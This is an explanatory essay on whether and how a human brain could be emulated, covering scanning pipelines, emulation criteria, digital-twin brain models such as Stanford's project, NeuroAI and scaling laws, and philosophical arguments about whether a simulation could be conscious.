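In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two hoped that a more abstract level would be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. The poll is weak evidence about the brain, but it shows that even interested experts disagreed widely. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

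### Grades of success

The levels describe how much detail goes into a model. Sandberg and Bostrom grade the result on a separate scale. Its lowest grades are a parts list for the brain, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation.

A "functional brain emulation" would reproduce basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn across the full human range without being a copy of any particular person. An "individual" emulation would resemble one person's brain more than any other brain and keep most of that person's memories and skills. Three further grades concern whether the emulation could fill a social role such as a job, whether it would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave these three aside because they are poorly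 understood and hard to test.

A simulated brain that thinks and feels, as popularly predicted, would have to reach the species-generic grade and also be conscious. A team could truthfully announce a functional emulation of a human brain even if the emulation slept and woke realistically but could not hold a conversation.

### From a living brain to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on scanning a preserved brain. Zanichelli and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which researchers record the living brain. The whole procedure then has six steps.

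1. Researchers record the living brain. They use microscopes to watch thousands of neurons that glow when active, or insert electrodes, which catch individual spikes but usually reach fewer cells. They also switch chosen neurons on or off and observe what follows.
2. They fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick.
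3. They photograph the slices. An electron microscope can resolve individual synapses but reveals little about their molecules. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it preserves labels that identify particular molecules.
4. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading.
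5. Modellers assign parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. They tune these until the model reproduces the recordings.
6. They run the model and compare it with recordings they did not use for tuning. They also connect it to a simulated or robotic body, whose senses supply its input and whose movements it controls.

Sandberg and Bostrom called the fifth step, estimating parameters from images, the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan, and one of the key research questions for the whole plan. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to respond, yet they look just like active ones under an electron microscope. A model that matches a neuron's activity may still have the wrong parameters, because different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity.

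The first step matters because recordings from the same brain narrow the choice. But researchers cannot record every neuron in a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. They propose to learn from small animals how structure predicts function, a problem they describe as unsolved, and then to apply what they learn to brains that nobody can record in full.

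A scan would also miss whatever the brain holds only as ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulated person to forget the moments just before the scan but keep their identity. They point to people who recovered from near-drowning in cold water even though their brain activity had temporarily stopped.

The body in the last step matters because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. The spinal cord matters too, because it stores some learned control of movement. If engineers attached a standard spinal cord to an emulated brain, the emulated person might need months to learn to use it, and would be practically paralysed in the meantime. Scanning the person's own cord would avoid this with little extra work, since the cord has only about one neuron for every 10,000 in the brain.

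### The 2025 criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom's list puts all kinds of biological detail on a single scale, but a real model may have excellent wiring but crude neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade each feature separately. The table below gives the ends of their scales, from their October 2025 preprint, beside the minimum they set in their final report of January 2026.

| Feature | Least detailed | Most detailed | Minimum for an emulation |
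|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate map of synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all in the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons | Diverse types |
| Plasticity | None | Growth and pruning of connections | None |
| Neuron model | Artificial units without spikes | Neurons divided into compartments | Point neurons |
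| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | No representation of time | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |

They also grade what a model does: how complex its behaviour is, how much of a personality it has, whether it copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. When they rated existing models on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them.

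Because of the gaps in the last column, a model could meet the minimum with synapses that never change and no dopamine or serotonin. This may be a sensible threshold for a first insect emulation, but a human emulation built to the same standard could not form lasting memories. It would therefore fail Sandberg and Bostrom's species-generic grade, which requires the full human capacity to learn.

### Mandelbaum's objection from brain chemistry

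In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) disputes the idea that copying a brain's wiring would copy the mind. He gives little weight to the objection that minds need bodies, because adding senses and surroundings would be easy compared with copying the brain. His main objection is that a connectome omits serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many neuropeptides. Even in *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation, which can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts or silence an entire circuit. Drugs can send people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without changing the connectome, which suggests that wiring alone does not determine a person's state of mind.

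Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with two unattractive options. They can become "subneural functionalists", who hold that the functions that make up a mind operate below the level of the neuron, perhaps in its biochemistry. Engineers would then have to copy the brain in far more detail, possibly down to every molecule, and emulation would lose its main advantage over explaining the brain. Or they can accept the biological theory of consciousness, according to which consciousness depends on the brain's particular biological machinery. A silicon copy would then not be conscious, however detailed it was.

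The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory partly with an experiment on vision. People briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then picks a row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is, but if asked for all the letters, they can still report only three or four. Block infers that they were conscious of all twelve, and so that global workspace theory is wrong to imply that consciousness consists in information being available for report. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled the biological theory out, not that Block is right.

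He adds that an emulation without feelings might never do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a system that felt nothing might want nothing. Many philosophers also think that beliefs require desires. If they are right, such a system would have no beliefs either. People who hope to put millions of emulated researchers to work would then have only "giant calculators" that they could neither control nor understand.

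The chemical objection succeeds against plans to copy wiring alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not propose that. They wrote that it is "probably crucial" to model all the brain's modulatory interactions, and their levels include modulation from level 5 onwards. A model can also go below the level of the neuron without copying every molecule. By their estimates, tracking chemical concentrations requires 10²⁵ operations a second, while tracking single molecules requires 10⁴³. Mandelbaum's subneural functionalism covers both kinds of model, although their computing requirements differ by a factor of 10¹⁸.

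Mandelbaum is more persuasive about how much work the chemistry would take. In their summary table, Sandberg and Bostrom rate undiscovered neuromodulators as a minor problem, expecting them to resemble the known ones. Elsewhere they call modelling these interactions "a sizeable challenge", which seems nearer the truth, since an emulation could still meet the 2025 minimum with no neuromodulators.

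The argument about motivation is weaker, because it works only if the emulation omits the relevant chemistry. Dopamine affects what people do through its physical effects on their neurons. A model that reproduced those effects would behave like a motivated person, whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum could reply that the emulated researchers would not really want anything, but they would still do their research.

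These replies do not address the biological theory. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a conscious emulation requires multiple realisability, the assumption that different physical systems can have the same mental state, but nothing in their engineering plan supports that assumption.

### Shores's objections from wholes and noise

Shores accepts that a mind could in principle run on different hardware, but doubts that engineers can build one from the bottom up. He draws on Todd Feinberg's view that the brain's layers all work together, with none emerging above the rest. When someone recognises their grandmother, cells that respond to lines, to shapes and to her face must all be active at once. If that is right, Shores argues, programmers would need to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones.

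This does not follow. Every gnat in a swarm may depend on every other, but it still reacts to the gnats around it, so a programmer who captures those reactions also captures the dependence. Similarly, the whole brain influences each neuron through the neuron's synapses and the chemicals around it. Shores's objection would work if the whole brain influenced its neurons by some route that bypassed these local causes, but he gives no evidence of one. In practice, though, neuromodulators can change how a neuron fires, so researchers who study it in isolation may record the wrong rule for its firing.

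Shores also argues that the brain uses continuous quantities, such as the interval between two spikes, whereas a digital computer must round every number. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that rounding does no harm once the errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. With 16 bits, a computer can divide a range of 100 mV, about the height of a spike, into 65,536 steps of roughly 0.0015 mV. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in recordings of brain activity at tens of microvolts, or at least 0.01 mV, several times the size of a step.

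Shores answers that noise is useful. He cites research by A. F. Murray in which analogue noise helped artificial neural networks to learn, and concludes that digital noise might be inadequate. But programmers can add noise to a digital model in steps much finer than the brain's fluctuations, and can use a physical source if noise generated by a formula is not random enough. To sustain his objection, Shores would have to show that learning depends on differences too small to distinguish from the noise.

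His last objection is that the brain's noise may be "wild", a term from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. In wild randomness, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and each one affects what happens long afterwards. An emulation and its original might therefore drift apart until they were different people. Mandelbrot's examples include stock market crashes, but a neuron's voltage stays within a narrow range, which limits the size of its fluctuations. Some drift is still likely, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow for it. They ask only that the emulation behave as the original might have done if it had experienced the same noise. Drift is a problem for people who hope to survive as an emulation, but it does not show that the copy was inaccurate when it was made.

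### Deciding which details matter

Copying a brain requires less understanding than explaining it, but it does require some. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to tell them which data are relevant. They need those theories before they slice the brain, because slicing destroys it. If a team discovers afterwards that it should have labelled a certain receptor, it may have to start again with another brain.

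Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which details to include as a central unresolved question. They do not know how much a faithful emulation depends on neuromodulators, particular proteins, glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell) or gap junctions, which link neurons electrically. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance*, a short summary of their work, researchers must find out which structures are essential and which are "nice-to-have" before they attempt a mammal's brain. It recommends doing this in animals with fewer than a million neurons.

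Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a way to find out how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could of a small system as a "gold standard", then simplify it step by step and note when its behaviour began to change. Because the test depends on the accuracy of the first model, they would have to check that model against the living animal, ideally with perturbation tests. They would also have to repeat the test for different kinds of behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation could ignore the growth of new neurons if it ran for only a few days, but perhaps not if it had to consolidate memories over the long term.

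This kind of knowledge is much more modest than a theory of thought. A modeller must know how strongly dopamine changes the firing of a certain type of neuron, but not why that change makes someone want a cup of coffee. Even so, people who want to explain the brain first are also trying to learn which of its features are essential, and both groups need many of the same experiments to find out.

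## The view that learning from data will replace both

A third group hopes to let training determine which of the brain's details matter, rather than work that out in advance. Its members use artificial neural networks, programs built from simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. They train a network by giving it examples and repeatedly changing the weights to reduce its errors.

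Some of these researchers train networks on recordings of brain activity to respond as a brain does. The result is an output-matching model, because the training doesn't require the network to produce its responses by the same mechanisms as the brain. Others train networks on text, images and video, and take little interest in the brain. If their systems learn to do everything people can do, nobody will need a simulated brain for its abilities, though some may still want one for medical research or to preserve a person.

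### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

Neuroscientists call a model a digital twin if it is trained on recordings from a brain to predict that brain's activity. Others use the term more ambitiously. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026) describes a digital twin as a recreation of a single brain that can still learn and adapt. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick adds that a twin must stay connected to the living brain through data. A Chinese team used the term differently again when it named its simulation of 86 billion point neurons the Digital Twin Brain.

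The best-known digital twin models part of a mouse's visual system. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice watching videos, then trained a four-part network to predict the recordings.

The "perspective" part uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looks from where the mouse is. The "modulation" part takes in the mouse's running and the width of its pupils, which indicate how alert it is. Both feed the "core", which does most of the work. It picks out visual features in each stretch of video and carries information forward from earlier moments. Finally, the "readout" part predicts each neuron's activity from the core's features at one place in the image, the place that neuron responds to. In outline, the sum for a neuron is:

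predicted activity = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here each f is the strength of one feature at that place, and each w is a weight specific to that neuron. A neuron that prefers vertical edges would have a large weight on any feature that vertical edges make strong.

No mouse can watch videos attentively for days, so Wang and colleagues pooled recordings from eight mice. They trained one shared core on more than 900 minutes of these recordings, covering around 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. Then they froze the core and reused it in models of new mice, fitting only the other three parts to between 4 and 76 minutes of each new mouse's recordings. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on the same recordings from the new mice.

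A neuron never responds the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not match a recording exactly. The researchers therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by their estimate of the best correlation any model could reach. If a perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.8 and theirs reached 0.52, the score would be 0.65.

Models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of recordings to pass a median score of 0.65 on new natural videos in every mouse, while models with the ready-made core needed less than 30. The core also helped with kinds of image that the researchers had left out of the training, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting patches of stripes. For the stripes, models with the core passed a score of 0.55 with 16 minutes of ordinary video, while models trained from scratch needed over an hour.

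This is an achievement because earlier models trained on natural videos had struggled with artificial patterns. An essay in The Transmitter suggests that the learning carries over because different brains may build their activity from shared elements, much as different authors use the same letters and grammar. Most of the gain came from the amount of data. Removing the perspective part or the modulation part lowered accuracy by less than 3 percent.

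Still, the twin is far from a simulation of a whole mouse brain. Its training set contained about one in a thousand of the brain's neurons. A model that scores 0.65 accounts for roughly 42 percent (0.65 squared) of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

Researchers already use twins for experiments that would be impossible in an animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images for each neuron. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rest mainly on predicted responses, and they kept only neurons that their models predicted well. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that the mouse twin agreed closely with direct measurements of which edges each neuron responds to most strongly. But the twin tended to locate the spot each neuron responds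 to nearer the centre of the screen than the traditional method did, and the researchers were not certain which was right.

The design also prevents researchers from testing the twin by perturbing its neurons, which is the best available check on whether a model correctly represents cause and effect in the brain. The readout predicts each neuron's activity from the core's features, not from the other predicted neurons. Switching off one of these neurons in the model would therefore not change the others, whereas in a living cortex its neighbours would lose an input. Wang and colleagues' model does not send signals along the connections between neurons. It did help to predict which neurons connect to which, because a neuron's connections are related to what it responds to.

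### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to do something similar for the whole human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or around 140 hours per person. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are paying for it, with a further gift from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford would not disclose the amount.

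Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) divides the work into ten campaigns, each adding another area of mental life. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced. The team will train a model on the results, test it on other laboratories' data and on conditions not used in training, and compare it with simpler models. It promises to make the data and models freely available. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, hopes that doctors could eventually use such a model to work out where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy.

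Meta, the owner of Facebook, has already tried this on a smaller scale. Its TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts how a person's brain will respond to video, sound and language. It was trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans, according to The Transmitter. On the cleanest data, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the average response of a group. It also predicted the average response of people who were not in its training data better than most of those people's own scans did. This is possible because one person's scan contains noise and personal quirks that averaging removes. The result suggests that TRIBE v2 is a better model of a typical brain than of any particular person's.

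The Transmitter reported that questions remain about both the feasibility and the scientific usefulness of the Stanford project. Nine days after the project was announced, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. The 14,000 hours of data may also not be enough. The team plans to measure how its model's accuracy improves as the data grow, which should show fairly early whether further scanning is worth the money. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, IBM researcher Takuya Ito names the cost and difficulty of brain measurements as a central constraint on the whole field.

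The doubts about usefulness are more fundamental. They concern what a scanner can detect and how much we would learn from a model that predicts its readings.

### What a scanner can and cannot resolve

The Stanford team will use two kinds of scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which increases where neurons have been more active. Freethink's *In a hole in Earth's magnetic field* notes that this measurement is indirect and compares it to a flipbook rather than a video. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond fully, thousands of times longer than a spike lasts.

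Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the tiny magnetic fields that electric currents in neurons produce outside the head. Stanford's wearable MEG helmet can track changes from one millisecond to the next. But locating a signal's source is difficult, because many arrangements of current inside the head can produce the same field outside it.

Stanford's fMRI scanner can distinguish points about a millimetre apart. That is very fine for a scan of a living person, but a cubic millimetre of human brain contains tens of thousands of neurons. If half became more active and the other half less, the blood flow might hardly change. Neither scanner can record individual spikes or synapses.

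Combining the scanners helps, but it does not recover everything each one misses. Suppose the brain had only two regions, A and B, and an experiment lasted only two moments. Also suppose that fMRI measured only each region's total activity over both moments, and MEG measured only the total activity of both regions at each moment. All three patterns below would give a total of 4 for each region and 4 for each moment.

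| What happened | A, moment 1 | A, moment 2 | B, moment 1 | B, moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A was active, then B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B was active, then A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both were active throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Real scanners are better than this, since fMRI gives some information about timing and MEG gives some about location, but the same difficulty remains and grows with the number of neurons. Participants will also use the two scanners one after the other, so the recordings will not capture the same moments of brain activity.

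The Stanford researchers acknowledge that their approach depends on a further assumption, which they call the "Super-Resolution Modeling Hypothesis". It holds that a model that has to match both scanners and people's behaviour will end up with finer detail than either scanner recorded, comparable to recordings from inside the skull. This could work if brain activity is regular enough to make most of the other patterns that would fit the data implausible. Software that sharpens blurred photographs relies on the same principle. After learning from many faces, it can turn a blur into a convincing face, though perhaps not the right one. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients.

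A digital twin of a person's brain can match a scan without identifying the processes that produced the signal, so a good match is not enough. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people, each representing the brain as 90 connected regions. The researchers adjusted each model until its simulated fMRI signal resembled that person's scan. In a test on 2,018 of the people, individual models fitted the scans 12 percent better on average than models of a whole group.

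### Testing the twin with a diary

In Zanichelli and colleagues' example, a language model trained on someone's diary invents the memories that the diary omits. The same problem applies to brain recordings. The Stanford team's 140 hours per person would be a lot of scanning, but only 0.06 percent of the about 234,000 hours that someone spends awake over 40 years, at 16 hours a day. Most of that person's memories would never come up while they were being scanned.

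Two people could differ only in one childhood memory. If neither thinks of it in the scanner, their recordings might be the same. Training would then produce the same model for both, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. A larger network would not help, because the recordings don't contain the missing information.

Supporters of digital twins could reply that memories leave traces in how people react to other things, so a good enough model might infer them. This must be true of some memories. A fear of dogs, for example, might show up when the person watches a film with a dog in it. But the model would still have to guess whether a dog had bitten the person, chased them or belonged to a frightening neighbour.

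The argument is weaker against a model of people in general. A model could have made-up childhood memories and still reason, plan and hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues' success with unfamiliar images shows that a network can learn regularities that hold beyond its training examples. Training on recordings might therefore produce a general model of human responses, but it is a poor way to preserve a particular person. That would require examining where the brain stores information it isn't currently using, such as its synapses.

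### Prediction without explanation

Even a successful twin might leave neuroscientists with little idea of how the brain works. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are divided over this. It also reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this question in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, and also discussed whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body.

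The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick objected in The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box." Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave an example of the problem when they trained a network on simulated orbits. It predicted very well where planets would go next, but when they adapted it to calculate the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. An essay in The Transmitter takes Vafa's result as a sign that people are still needed to turn a mass of data into a short, portable explanation.

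Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but suggests treating them as biologists treat fruit flies, as convenient subjects to alter and study. Researchers can train a language model further on brain recordings, so that its internal activity resembles the brain's more closely, and then experiment on it. Such experiments may still explain little, since Jonas and Kording had complete access to the MOS 6502 chip and learnt little about how it worked.

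A twin can still be useful. A doctor who wanted to know which patients would respond to a drug could use accurate predictions even without an explanation for them, though relying on them would be riskier for a drug or disease that was not in the training data.

### What artificial intelligence took from neuroscience

Researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make brain simulation unnecessary do not have to solve any of these problems, because they are not trying to match a brain. Neuroscience had some influence on their methods, but most of it was long ago.

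The basic unit of a neural network began as a simplified model of a neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that switches on when enough of its inputs are on, and showed that networks of such units could carry out logical operations. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a version that learnt from examples how much weight to give each input. A modern unit still multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. It usually has no spikes, no chemistry and no voltage that leaks away over time, so it is cruder than even a point neuron.

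Convolution, which Wang and colleagues also used in their core, comes from research on vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the cat's visual cortex that responded to edges at a particular angle in one small part of the scene. Others responded to the same kind of edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks to read handwriting.

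A convolution slides one small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. If a row of six pixels has brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, a filter with weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, giving 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The single 1 marks the edge between dark and light. Because the network uses the same filter everywhere, it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image.

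Reward learning has a more tangled history. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to expect rewards. In the method that Sutton developed, called temporal-difference learning, a program updates its expectations using an error:

error = reward now + value of what comes next − value expected before

This version leaves out the discount that programs usually apply to later rewards. Suppose an animal has learnt that a light means juice worth 1. If the juice arrives and nothing else is coming, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this error. They fire more for unexpected juice, at their usual rate for expected juice and less when expected juice does not come. The mathematics,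 which psychology had helped to inspire, therefore helped to explain the brain.

Much of current AI did not come from neuroscience. Programmers usually train neural networks by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in this form. The transformer, the design behind most language models, came out of research on machine translation. One of its main operations is called "attention", but engineers did not base it on how the brain pays attention.

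### Whether AI needs more from the brain

In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and colleagues argue that AI should borrow from the brain again. "NeuroAI" is their name for the field where neuroscience and AI meet. They point out that animals evolved the abilities to see, move and survive over hundreds of millions of years, while language evolved in only a very short time. They think most of the work of building a general intelligence is matching what animals can do, and that the remaining step to human intelligence is much smaller.

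They therefore propose an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine had to pass for a person in a written conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to deal with its surroundings as well as the living animal does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers could begin with simpler animals and work upwards, using simulated bodies before real robots. Zador and colleagues also want AI research to draw on the energy efficiency of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

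More recent work in NeuroAI makes a similar case. In a February lecture at Stanford, *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, Nayebi (2026) listed abilities that animals have but engineers have not yet reproduced in AI agents: predicting and planning, controlling a body flexibly, and learning on their own throughout life. His examples of AI misunderstanding the physical world came from a video generator released in February 2024, which is old by the field's standards. Planning also looks like a weak item on the list now that AI agents can carry out long programming tasks. Lifelong learning is a stronger one, because conversations do not change the weights of most language models.

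The opposing view is that scale has made further borrowing from biology unnecessary. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own ideas of how people think into their systems, only for general methods that used more computing power to outperform them. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. His argument carries some weight because he had himself borrowed from the study of animals.

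Jared Kaplan and colleagues quantified this idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls steadily as the training data grow. If the model is large enough, the loss is proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of text. Ten times as much text therefore reduces the loss by about 20 percent, and a hundred times as much reduces it by about 35 percent.

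Improvement at that rate requires vast amounts of data, which is a large part of why language models have advanced much faster than digital twins. Developers could collect text that people had already written, but every hour of brain imaging needs a volunteer and an expensive scanner. If brain models improved at the same rate, which nobody has shown, the Stanford team would need 140,000 hours of scanning to cut its error by a fifth.

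Zador and colleagues are probably right that AI researchers could still learn a lot from animals about movement and energy use. That doesn't mean a machine must match a squirrel before it can think. Language models already write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, though none could build a dam. The embodied Turing test leaves out most of what people mean by thought, and is more useful for identifying what robots lack.

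### The odds that emulation comes first

Forecasters overwhelmingly expect AI to reach human ability by some route other than copying a brain. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) combines predictions from users of a forecasting website into a single estimate. In October 2025, 434 forecasters together gave emulation a 1.3 percent chance of being the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. The estimate was the same that November and had been 1.5 percent in December 2024.

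The number may partly reflect opinions that people formed years ago and never revised, since only five forecasters joined between December 2024 and October 2025. A more important limitation is that it compares two technologies and does not measure how likely emulation is. A forecaster who was certain that engineers would emulate a human brain in 2070, but almost sure that other AI would reach human level before then, could answer 1 percent. Someone who thought emulation impossible would give nearly the same answer. The first forecaster might also think that AI makes emulation more likely by speeding up the research that emulation needs.

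## The view that a simulation would not have a mind

Some scientists and philosophers think that even a perfect computer simulation of a brain would have no mind. They may mean that the simulation could not think, or that it would think, talk and act like a person without being conscious.

### Whether the brain does something no computer can

The physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known argument for the first claim in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It implies that if a computer proves theorems by fixed rules that cover basic arithmetic and never contradict each other, there is at least one true statement it cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their brains must do something no computer can calculate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that this happens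 in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, through quantum processes that obey physics nobody has yet worked out.

The usual reply to Penrose is that mathematicians know less than he supposed. A computer can also prove that the statement is true if the rules are consistent. To do better than the computer, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning never contradicts itself, and their mistakes make that hard to claim. The physics is also doubtful. Computers can calculate ordinary quantum mechanics, though often very slowly, so quantum effects alone would not make the brain impossible to simulate. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in microtubules would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too soon to influence a spike. Hameroff disputed his figures.

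Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, sees little evidence that neurons do anything uncomputable. Even if they did, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* points out, that would rule out only simulation on ordinary digital computers, and an analogue machine might still use the same physics.

### Searle's simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. The person answers perfectly without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, and that a machine with a mind would need causal powers equal to those of the brain. He added that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench them, so nobody should expect a simulated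 brain to produce a mind.

The Chinese room is the weaker of the two arguments, because the person in the room is only one part of the system, and no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Chalmers calls such a person a "causal facilitator" and would not expect them to have whatever experiences the system has.

Searle's comparison with a simulated storm is harder to dismiss, but it works only if consciousness resembles wetness, which depends on actual water. A reader commenting on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that a simulated calculator really does add. Adding means getting from certain inputs to certain outputs by a suitable procedure, so anything that carries out the procedure is adding. This reply assumes that consciousness resembles addition, and neither example gives a reason to prefer one assumption over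 the other.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma distinguish a description of a brain from a running emulation. A film of a brain, or a file containing its connectome, only describes it, whereas a running emulation might have the brain's organisation in its own physical processes. If it does, and if consciousness depends only on that organisation, then the emulation is conscious even though it is a simulation. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The argument is still useful because it clarifies that opponents need to identify a feature that matters to consciousness and that the simulation lacks.

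### Seth and the living body

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and suggests that consciousness depends on being alive. A living body continually rebuilds itself and has to keep its temperature, blood chemistry and energy supply within narrow limits, whereas a computer has no comparable need to maintain itself. Seth argues that the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the body, and that emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this work.

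Seth also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain computes from what it is made of. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, gives the example of neurons that interact with the body's metabolism. A complete simulation of the brain would therefore have to include metabolism.

This example can support two conclusions. Metabolism may matter because it changes when neurons fire, in which case modellers can add it, though this takes more data and computing. Or it may matter in itself, in which case simulating it would no more contribute to experience than simulating rain makes anything wet. Only the second conclusion rules out a conscious emulation, and it needs a further reason to think that real metabolism contributes to experience apart from its effects on neurons. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner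 adds that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might build them into a machine that was not alive.

Seth allows in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He told Nautilus that simulating a brain on current computers is not the same as building a conscious system, but added that he might be wrong.

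### Integrated information theory's verdict on computers

Integrated information theory leads to a more precise objection. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the theory ties consciousness to physical relations of cause and effect, which are neither computational nor distinctively biological. The theory's predictions had mixed results in the Cogitate experiment.

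Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start from five features they believe every experience has. An experience exists for the person who has it, has parts, is specific, is unified, and has definite limits. They then look for a physical system whose causes and effects have matching features. Suppose part C of a circuit is on if exactly one of A and B was on a moment earlier, and off otherwise. If C is off, A and B must have been both on or both off. C's present state therefore narrows down the circuit's past, and it narrows down the future in the same way. Phi measures how much of this cause-and-effect structure the system would lose if it were cut where a cut makes the least difference. Where candidate systems overlap, they hold that only the one with the highest phi is conscious.

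A brain's neurons are densely connected and feed back on one another, so its phi should be high. A transistor connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with very little phi, even while running an exact simulation of a human brain. They compare this with a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer.

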